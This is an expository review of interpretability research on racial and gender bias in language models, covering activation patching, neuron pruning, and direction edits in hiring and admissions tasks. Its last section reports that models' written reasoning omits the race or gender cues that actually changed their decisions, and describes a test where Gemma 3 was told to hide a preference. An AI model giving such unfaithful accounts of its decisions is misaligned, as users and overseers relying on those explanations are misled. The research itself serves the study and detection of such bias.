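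### What a successful patch locates

Some patches succeed for trivial reasons. If a prompt mentions Alice once and both names are single tokens, replacing Alice's token embedding with James's produces the James prompt, so the recovery is 1. Replacing the whole hidden state after the last layer, at the position the output layer uses, also gives a recovery of 1. Neither result locates where the model "stores" a bias. Patches at the layers in between are more informative because they show how far information about the name has travelled by each layer.

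Chen and colleagues traced such a path in five search models that others had fine-tuned from BERT and its smaller relatives. Their documents differed in words such as "men" and "women", and they excluded cases where the gendered term was a proper name. In a model that scores a document from its classifier token, patching the gendered word had less effect in later layers, while patching the classifier token had more. In a model that averages all positions, the effect stayed at the gendered word. BERT fine-tuned on Social IQa probably resembles the first model if its output layer also uses a classifier token.

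An early layer can have a large effect on the answer without acting on it directly. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told Llama 3.2 (1B) to answer exam questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". Only the identity word changed, and none of the identities was a name. They selected questions that the model answered correctly with one identity and incorrectly with another, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

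The largest effects came from the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11. In the first layer, patching the feed-forward output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. Yet only feed-forward parts near the end of the model affected the output directly. The early layers seem to build a richer representation of the identity, which attention heads then pass on. Names could follow the same route, although the model would need extra layers to combine the pieces of a split name. The model was probably nearly undecided on the selected questions, since identity had a tiny effect on average. Identities with negative attributes lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 compared with positive ones.

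*It's How You Ask* (2026) also found the largest effects in early layers. It used 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in wording associated with women or men, rather than in names. It measured how far each patch moved the output from its original value, not whether the output moved towards that of the other prompt. By that measure, a patch that merely disrupts the model also looks important, and disruption in an early layer affects all the layers after it.

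A copied activation may also be too weak to change the output. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo-7B-Instruct describe patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients were women. In layer 18, the researchers copied a feed-forward activation from the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" to the last token of the disease's name. A plain copy did not change the patient's gender, but multiplying it by two or more made every patient male. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson became Mr. John Smith. Race was harder to change by patching a single layer, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. The model can therefore use gender information at this position, but ordinary text may never produce an activation that strong.

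### Names in admissions and hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, swapped activations between names. They asked the instruction-tuned models Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 (3B) to make university admission and hiring decisions. Among applicants with the same qualifications, Gemma admitted 62% of those with White-associated names and about 50% of those with Black-associated names.

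In one of their pairs, Scott applies with a grade average of 3.46 and Deandre with 1.61. Copying the whole hidden state from Deandre's prompt into Scott's would bring the poor grades along with the name. Nguyen and Tan therefore trained a procedure to find a part of the hidden state, a subspace with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, and copied only that:

h′ = part of h(Scott) outside the subspace + part of h(Deandre) inside it

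The patch succeeds if Gemma then makes the same decision about Scott's application as it would if the application had Deandre's name on it. Patching at the final position of the prompt succeeded in up to 85% of admissions cases (in layer 10) and 84% of hiring cases (in layer 12), compared with about 50% by chance. In Llama, the highest success rate was 72%.

At the last token of the name, Gemma reached at most 66%. Nguyen and Tan suspect the figure is lower because names differ in length, so the position that holds the end of one name may hold another word in the paired prompt. The result is therefore not good evidence that the model represents race more weakly at the name.

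Nguyen and Tan call the result a "race subspace", but it was trained only to reproduce the effect of changing the name, so it may also encode gender, social class or anything else about the names that affects the decision. Many of the Asian names, such as Li Wei and Ming Hao, also have two words, while the White, Black and Latino names have one.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used patching to test whether Llama 3 (8B) associates names with race. They copied activations for names such as DeShawn and Jake into a placeholder in a prompt about whether the placeholder refers to race or color. This raised the probability of "race" by 0.345 more than that of "color" in the instruction-tuned model, but by only 0.038 more in the base model. Instruction tuning may have made the racial association of names easier to express, but the base model could also be worse at answering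 such questions. Because "race" and "color" were the only options, the test could not show whether the model associates names more strongly with gender or age than with race.

### A circuit that copies names

A component may depend on a name because the model needs that name to complete the text correctly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the smallest GPT-2 model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is Mary, because John is the subject of the second clause. GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

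Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to a circuit, or connected set of components, containing 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. Others carry this information to the final position, where it reduces attention to John. "Name mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. When the researchers calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

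In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) checked one of these heads by a different method. They trained a second network to generate texts that produce nearly the same activation as a given text. In their example, Justin receives something in the original text and in all the generated ones, so the head's activation contains the name itself.

If Alice replaces Mary, the activations of the name movers have to change for GPT-2 to write the right name. Patching one of these heads would therefore show a strong dependence on the name even without any bias. The answers in Social IQa rarely require copying a name, but the model still has to track who needs rest and who gave the advice. Inserting James's activation into a story about Alice could change the answer simply by breaking the link between two mentions of her.

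A useful control is to patch between two names with similar associations, such as Alice and Emily. If this changes the output as much as patching between Alice and James, the component probably tracks the name's identity rather than its gender association. The comparison should use the absolute change in the output, not the recovery.

Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, so their results don't show whether the circuit works as well for Andrine. Even under favourable conditions, the model makes mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model answered 79.7% of the paper's prompts correctly, although this figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.3%, which is based only on comparing the scores of two names. If the model tracks rare names less reliably, its answers could vary more even without any stereotype about the people who have them.

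### Switching off neurons for a fact

Research on ablating individual neurons includes *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), in which Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons BERT uses to complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is". They gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and estimated its contribution by adding up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded at each step. They found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact.

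Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose a similar number of neurons by activation alone, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. High activation was therefore a poor guide to a neuron's influence on the answer, and the same may be true of the neurons that Jeoung and colleagues recorded as active on rare names.

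### Pruning neurons that matter for Black-associated names

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, applied pruning to name sensitivity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A typical prompt asks what initial offer to make when buying a bicycle from Jamal Washington or Hunter Becker. The researchers used 64 first names with strong racial associations and ran each prompt 100 times. Their measure of bias is the standardised mean difference:

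SMD = (mean offer for Black-associated names − mean offer for White-associated names) / standard deviation within the groups

If offers within each group have a standard deviation of $50, an SMD of −0.59 means the model's suggested offers to Black-named sellers are about $30 lower on average.

To find what to prune, Ma and colleagues scored each neuron using its activation times its outgoing weights, summed over the prompt's tokens. Their "neurons" include attention units that compute queries, keys and values, unlike in the work on feed-forward neurons. They scored each attention head by the largest attention weight from any later token to the name.

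Ma and colleagues averaged the scores for each group of names and ranked the components. For neurons, they took the top 40% for Black-associated names and excluded any that were also in the top 35% for White-associated names. For heads, they took the top 40 for Black-associated names and excluded any in the top 5 for White-associated names. This should leave components that matter especially for Black-associated names. Ma and colleagues then set the activations of those neurons, or the value vectors of those heads, to zero.

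They tested three versions. The first pruned the components found with the same prompt. The second pruned only components found for all nine other products, and the third pruned only those found for all nine prompts about services, activities and finance, such as tax preparation, skiing and childcare costs. The table gives the average SMD over ten products.

| Components pruned | Neurons | Attention heads |
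|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Found with the same prompt | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Found with the nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Found with services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons nearly eliminated the bias for the prompt used to find them, but pruning neurons found in other contexts reduced bias by only about 37%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 40% when going from financial decisions to purchases, although the neurons were also found using services and activities. Pruning attention heads found in other contexts made almost no difference.

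The first result is a best case because Ma and colleagues chose the ten products with the largest disparities from 30 candidates and set the cutoffs by comparing how well the pruned models performed.

### Is there a general bias neuron?

Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to a context, and that no single "bias neuron" affects all outputs equally. They therefore argue that the law should hold companies that deploy a model for a particular purpose responsible for its biases in that use. The experiment is good evidence that this pruning method transfers poorly, but weaker evidence about how the model represents race.

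A neuron has to appear in nine sets to count as general, so the general sets are smaller than the sets for single prompts. Pruning them might reduce bias less because it changes less of the model. Removing the same number of neurons in each condition would show whether set size explains the difference.

The set difference also selects neurons even when the rankings for the two groups are identical. Taking the top 40% of one ranking and removing the top 35% of the other would still leave 5% of all neurons, those ranked between the two cutoffs. Conversely, a neuron that responds strongly to both groups of names, but with different values, can rank near the top of both lists. The procedure would then discard it, even if the difference between those values caused much of the bias.

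Between 12% and 16% of the neurons selected for a prompt about services, activities or finance were also in the set for a given product. Whether this is more than chance would produce depends on the size of the product's set. If the set contains 5% of all neurons, the overlap expected by chance is about 5%, and the observed overlap is two to three times that. If it contains 15%, the observed overlap is about what chance would produce. Ma and colleagues don't report pruning random sets of the same size, which would have been a helpful control.

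Nguyen and Tan found partial transfer using another method. In hiring prompts, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace learned from admissions with the average over all races. Gemma's bias score, which measures how much decisions differ between races for the same qualifications, fell by 63%, while the overall acceptance rate changed little. A stricter test was whether the subspace could reproduce the effect of changing a name. In hiring, it did this less well than a subspace learned from hiring. When they changed the applicant's description from running text to a list, the subspace did no better on this test than a random one. In Llama, the subspaces did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings. These results fit Ma and colleagues' view that the model represents race partly in a general way and partly in a context-specific way. However, both methods selected components by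 how they behaved in particular prompts, which can miss what the prompts have in common.

### Backup heads and damage

A model may still use a component even if switching it off changes nothing. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference between Mary and John fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspect this comes from dropout, which trains a model to cope with missing parts. Similar backups could explain why pruning heads from other contexts barely reduced the bias in Llama.

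Removing a component can strengthen a behaviour. Two heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the name they attend to, so the correct name scores higher without them. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal affects their circuit differently from the full model. The largest gap between the two effects was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Their account of how the model handles names is unusually detailed, but it therefore still leaves out components that matter.

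The value that replaces an activation also affects the result. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.1 for Alice and 4.9 for James. Setting it to zero removes about 5 from both, although they differ by only 0.2, and later layers may depend on the part they share. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average over many names, here 5.0, which removes only the difference. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and instead used averages from sentences with the same structure and three unrelated names. Ma and colleagues set activations to zero, which makes side effects more likely.

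Ablating a component also removes its other functions. Chen and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying gender information in their search models also match words between a query and a document. Mean-ablating these heads usually reduced the score gap between documents, but did not reduce some of the largest ones. In many of those cases, the neutral version of the document contained a word from the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?".

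Ma and colleagues checked whether pruning had damaged the model by counting how many of the pruned model's answers were numbers within the range of the original model's answers. At least 98% were, but a model that suggested the same price for every chair would also pass this test, and the test doesn't cover other tasks.

A model can get a perfect bias score while failing completely at its task. When Nguyen and Tan removed a random 500-dimensional subspace from layer 10 of Gemma, the model rejected every applicant to every university. Removing the race subspace in the hiring task had the same result. Both interventions produced a bias score of zero because the acceptance rate was zero for every group.

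## Editing race and gender directions, and checking the model's written reasoning

Editing a direction is more precise than pruning a neuron or an attention head, because it changes a hidden state only along that direction, while pruning removes everything the component does. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited race and gender directions in models that screen résumés. The edit nearly eliminated the gaps between groups, even though the directions came from a different set of prompts.

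### Moving a hidden state to the midpoint

To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks used inputs based on 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. The person's race and gender appear either in explicit words or only through a name and pronouns. For race, the researchers averaged a layer's hidden states over all token positions, once for inputs about White people (r₊) and once for inputs about Black people (r₋). They divided each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation σ, so that entries which vary a lot anyway don't dominate, and scaled the result to length 1:

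u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, scaled to length 1

The target value b lies halfway between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model runs, the edit replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

If a hidden state has a projection of 3 on u and the midpoint is 1, the edit subtracts 2 units along u. Suppose hidden states have two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0). The projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and

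h′ = (5, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6)

which has a projection of 1. A hidden state with a projection of −1 would move 2 units the other way and end at the same value. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every token position in every layer.

A simpler edit is to subtract the whole projection, setting it to zero. In preliminary tests this worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral Small, but it left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. This may be because the edit also removes what both groups share, the same problem that makes zero ablation of neurons risky.

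### Résumés with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés of IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. With these instructions and no further context, the four open models they tested selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates that differed by less than two percentage points.

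The gaps appeared when the prompt also named the employer and its locations and quoted its public careers page. Adding these details about Meta raised the gap in Mistral Small from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points, or 15 with particular instructions against bias, and they always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's page, so such phrases don't seem to explain the direction.

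The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could try it only on the open models. The table gives the edit's side effects in percent. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
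| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 75.67 | 75.19 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The interview rates are for prompts with realistic details. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in these rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't be the whole explanation for the smaller Gemma 3, whose rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The new overall rate is probably higher than the model's original rate for any group. Even if its race and gender gaps had both averaged 11 points over the four instructions, like Mistral Small's race gap (the largest in the open models with details about Meta), the original rate for Black women, the most favoured group, would have been about 53.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 64.5%. In prompts without the realistic details, where there was little bias to correct,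 no model's rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

Another experiment used anonymous résumés in which the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and broadly comparable in region and standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this experiment and one with a highly selective employer, the gaps reached 7.6 points, and the edit again removed most of them.

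The college experiment used anonymous résumés, so an edit that acted only on the effects of name frequency or tokenization would have changed nothing. The edited direction must therefore capture something that both names and colleges suggest. Race is the obvious candidate, though colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus.

### Why the two edits transferred differently

Nguyen and Tan found race subspaces by swapping names between applications, and they also used these subspaces to reduce bias. They first tried telling the models not to discriminate. That instruction raised Gemma 2B's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34 and made Llama 3.2 admit almost every university applicant.

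Their bias score compares the decisions on one set of qualifications under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name:

bias score = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation of the four decisions

where 1 means acceptance and 0 rejection. A profile on which two names succeed and two fail has a standard deviation of 0.5. If only one name gets a different decision, it is 0.43. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that the decision depended on the name for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

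Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races lowered this score by 57%, to 5.75. In hiring, the reduction was 38%. For Llama, the edit achieved a 32% reduction in admissions but did not work in hiring. Ma and colleagues' pruning also worked much less well outside the prompts used to choose the neurons, so Karvonen and Marks's result looks like an exception.

The results differ partly because the two papers use different measures. Karvonen and Marks report the difference between two average rates, which can be zero even if many individual decisions depend on the name, as long as equal numbers change in each direction. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every profile whose decision depends on the name. Their edit looks better when measured as a difference between average rates. In hiring, Gemma accepted White applicants 7.5 percentage points more often than Black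 applicants before the edit and 1.5 points less often after it. When Nguyen and Tan edited hiring decisions using the subspace learned from admissions, the gap fell from 9.75 points to 0.75.

The edit failed across prompt formats by either measure. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same applications as a bulleted list, the edit lowered Gemma's average acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. The score also fell, but mainly because the model rejected nearly everyone.

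Several differences between the studies could account for this. Nguyen and Tan learned each subspace from one template per task, whereas Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios, which tends to cancel features specific to any one scenario. Nguyen and Tan also flattened 500 dimensions at the final token of the prompt, just before the model outputs its decision. In an unfamiliar format, some of those dimensions may carry information about grades. The midpoint edit changes only one dimension per attribute, but throughout the model. Nguyen and Tan's models had 2 and 3 billion parameters, while Karvonen and Marks's had 12 to 27 billion. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't yet conclude that larger models have a more general representation of race.

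Karvonen and Marks tested whether their edit removes a gap, not whether it can make the model treat Scott's application as if it were Deandre's. Nguyen and Tan note that removal is easier, because disturbing part of the race information is enough.

The favoured groups differ between the studies too. Given only names, Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants, and Llama 3.2 preferred to hire Asian and Latino ones. The preference can also reverse within one model. In admissions, Gemma favoured White applicants most when it had only their names, but when the prompt stated the race instead, it accepted only 19% of them, compared with 57% of Black and 71% of Latino applicants. An edit that pushed every decision in one direction would therefore correct the bias in some settings and worsen it in others. Moving both groups to a common value avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing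 in advance which group the model favours.

### What a successful edit establishes

If editing a direction removes a gap and the model otherwise works as before, the gap depended on information along that direction. This result shows more than a probe, which can detect information but can't show that the model uses it. It also shows more than NameTrace's edit, which showed only that pushing hidden states along a direction could change a choice.

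Directions computed from names combine race with other things names suggest, such as social class in *AgentFairBench*, so the result does not identify which information is responsible. If a model rewarded candidates for seeming to come from poor families, editing a direction based on White and Black names could remove that effect too. An and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building their gender direction without names. A race direction built only from explicit statements of race would be a useful check on the résumé results.

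A successful edit doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work on LEACE, which makes the groups' average hidden states identical so that no linear probe can recover the property. Their own formula doesn't guarantee identical averages, because dividing by σ changes the direction of u so that it no longer points along the line between them.

Suppose the averages are (2, 4) and (−4, 0), and the entries have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Dividing the difference between the averages, (6, 4), by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8) and b is 1, as in the earlier example. The edit moves the averages to (−0.04, 1.28) and (−1.96, 2.72). Both now have a projection of 1 onto u, but they are still 2.4 units apart in another direction, where a new probe could find the difference.

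An edit that changes a model's output can even make the original property easier for probes to detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits meant to make Llama-2-7B prefer words of the other gender. Adding a gender direction switched the preference for 92.6% of hidden states, but newly trained probes recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The paper's own method switched the preference in 99.2% of cases and lowered the probes' accuracy to 63.3%.

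Leftover information may not matter to someone who only wants fair interview decisions, but it matters for the explanation because the model could use it in an untested setting. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a small worked example in which an edit has no effect in one context and reverses the output in another. It recommends testing edits across contexts and reporting how far they move hidden states from the values that ordinary inputs produce.

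### Effects through unused pathways

An edit can also produce the expected answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that returns its input x. Its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2 × (second entry) + (third entry)

The first entry follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third determines the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network seems to store its input along this direction, but the third entry still holds the old value. The output changed because the patch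 used the difference between the two runs in the unused first entry to make the second entry nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2's completion of sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction in the feed-forward activations of layer 8 to encode which name comes first. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire activation, which contains the direction, slightly strengthened that preference.

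This is possible because the feed-forward part's matrix W₂ maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its result. When Makelov and colleagues removed the components of their direction that lie in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In a comparable check on a direction in the full hidden state after the same layer, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They consider patches of the full hidden state less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for Nguyen and Tan's experiment.

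In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word *illusion* and call such cases discoveries about how a network distributes information. They note that the test for invisible components also flags the entry that actually produces the tiny network's output. Part of that entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), is invisible to the output weights, and patching along the remaining part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

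Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 result because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, since several components often contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for training each direction on a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting.

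The counterexample is a good reason not to rely on the test for invisible components. But it doesn't explain why copying part of an activation had a large effect when copying all of it had none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, address this more general puzzle. They prove that for small changes, and approximately for larger ones,

effect of the part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

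If copying the whole hidden state changes the output by 1 and copying a learned part of it changes the output by 3, copying the rest must change it by about −2. The part has a larger effect than the whole because copying it alone leaves out the rest, which normally offsets some of its effect. The larger effect doesn't show that the part represents the concept more cleanly.

Training often selects directions that affect the model's answer more than changing the whole input does, because the usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the desired answer becomes more probable. In a test with movie reviews, directions trained this way had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of changing the input in six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

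Nguyen and Tan trained their subspaces with cross-entropy, so their success rate of up to 85% may partly reflect that objective. One could check this by copying the whole hidden state between two applications that differ only in the name, then comparing the effect on the model's preference for "yes" with the effect of copying only the subspace. Karvonen and Marks face less of this risk because they computed their directions from group averages, without rewarding any effect on the decision. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), however, includes patching based on mean differences among the methods that can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. It also notes that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

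Still, an unused pathway is a less likely explanation for the résumé results, because it would have to cancel gaps of different sizes in four models, for both names and colleges, without creating new gaps in the opposite direction. A simpler explanation is that the edit gives both groups the same value of something the models use.

### Whether models mention the name in their reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit the influence of race and gender, so reading it may not replace editing hidden states. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings where the models had shown significant bias. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender.

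They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the name and pronouns. Again, the model never acknowledged the name or pronouns in its explanations. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Both times it noted that the candidate's experience was mainly in government and the military, but it judged Williams's core skills transferable and treated Baker's background as a reason for rejection.

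In these examples, the prompts made the model unlikely to mention race or gender. All of them included an instruction not to consider either, and the template for written explanations called for only one or two sentences. Citing a candidate's race would have shown that the model hadn't followed the instruction. The results show that this kind of explanation is no use for detecting bias, but they don't show how a model would explain its decisions without such instructions.

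In a larger study, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model reads a few inputs and suggests attributes that might influence decisions, and another writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. The tested model reasons about each version and then decides. When the two decisions differ, a third model checks whether the reasoning for either version cites the attribute as a reason for the decision. The researchers call an effect an "unverbalized bias" if it is statistically significant and the attribute is cited this way in at most 30% of these pairs.

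In hiring, names or affiliations associated with Black people raised the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points in five of the models, but weren't mentioned in the models' reasoning often enough to count as verbalized. All the unverbalized gender effects in the study favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minority applicants. The hiring data come from Karvonen and Marks, so the agreement with their results on that task is not fully independent. The automatic edits can also change more than gender. For example, one turned Neil into Neila, a much rarer name.

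The mention rates should be interpreted carefully because some decisions change by chance. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor's university application but admitted Christina Taylor with the same record. Across 1,290 pairs, changing the applicant from a man to a woman raised the admission rate by 4.3 percentage points. The reported p-value implies that the decision differed in roughly 205 pairs, with about 130 favouring the woman and 75 the man. If chance favours each equally often, it could explain up to 150 of these differences, so gender must have caused at least 55 or so (27%).

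A model that cited gender every time it affected a decision might therefore cite it in only 27% of the changed pairs, and the study would still count this as an unverbalized bias. Gemini cited gender in 10.9% of them, which is still too low, but is better compared with a figure like 27% than with 100%. Some of Claude's 63 résumés would also probably have received different decisions even if the names had stayed the same.

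The evidence is much stronger when the application states the person's ethnicity. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for minority applicants 6 points more often, and the published figures imply that ethnicity caused at least 60% of the changed decisions. The model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of them. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model suspected fraud when he was Caucasian and praised his strong income when he was African American.

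Models differ greatly in how often they mention demographics. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its responses to the original applications, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5%. Grok wrote that one applicant, Shanice, was "likely underrepresented minority based on name". In loan decisions, however, it often added that such details were irrelevant. The study counts these dismissals as mentions, so a high rate doesn't mean that the model correctly reported what influenced it.

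Two people labelled 100 explanations by hand and agreed reasonably well. The automatic detector matched their joint judgment in 84% of cases. Most of its errors were detecting a mention where there was none, so the true mention rates are probably somewhat lower. Arcuschin and colleagues also told Gemma 3 to favour certain applicants and either hide this preference or state it in its reasoning. Their method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones.

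Training a model to reason does not seem to make its written reasoning reveal more of its biases. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, had the same number of unverbalized biases in loan decisions as a related model without that training. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* likewise found that bias in the reasoning correlated only moderately with bias in the answer, with correlations mostly below 0.6 across five models and 11 kinds of bias.

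Reasoning can also change the decision, not just explain it. When Karvonen and Marks asked for an explanation before the answer, the gaps that Meta's company details had produced in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini disappeared. The gaps returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning weakened social stereotypes in some model families but left other word associations intact. A model may therefore behave differently when it writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly, so an edit that removes a gap in one mode needs testing in the other.

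Karvonen and Marks also looked inside models while the models wrote explanations. Tracing back from a layer about 70% of the way through revealed more features related to race and gender than tracing back from the final output. This could mean that the models process demographic information without mentioning it in the text. Karvonen and Marks call the analysis exploratory because it covered few models and depended on many choices by the researchers. A more direct test would apply the midpoint edit while a model explains its decisions, and check whether the same military background still counts against Todd Baker but not Tamika Williams.
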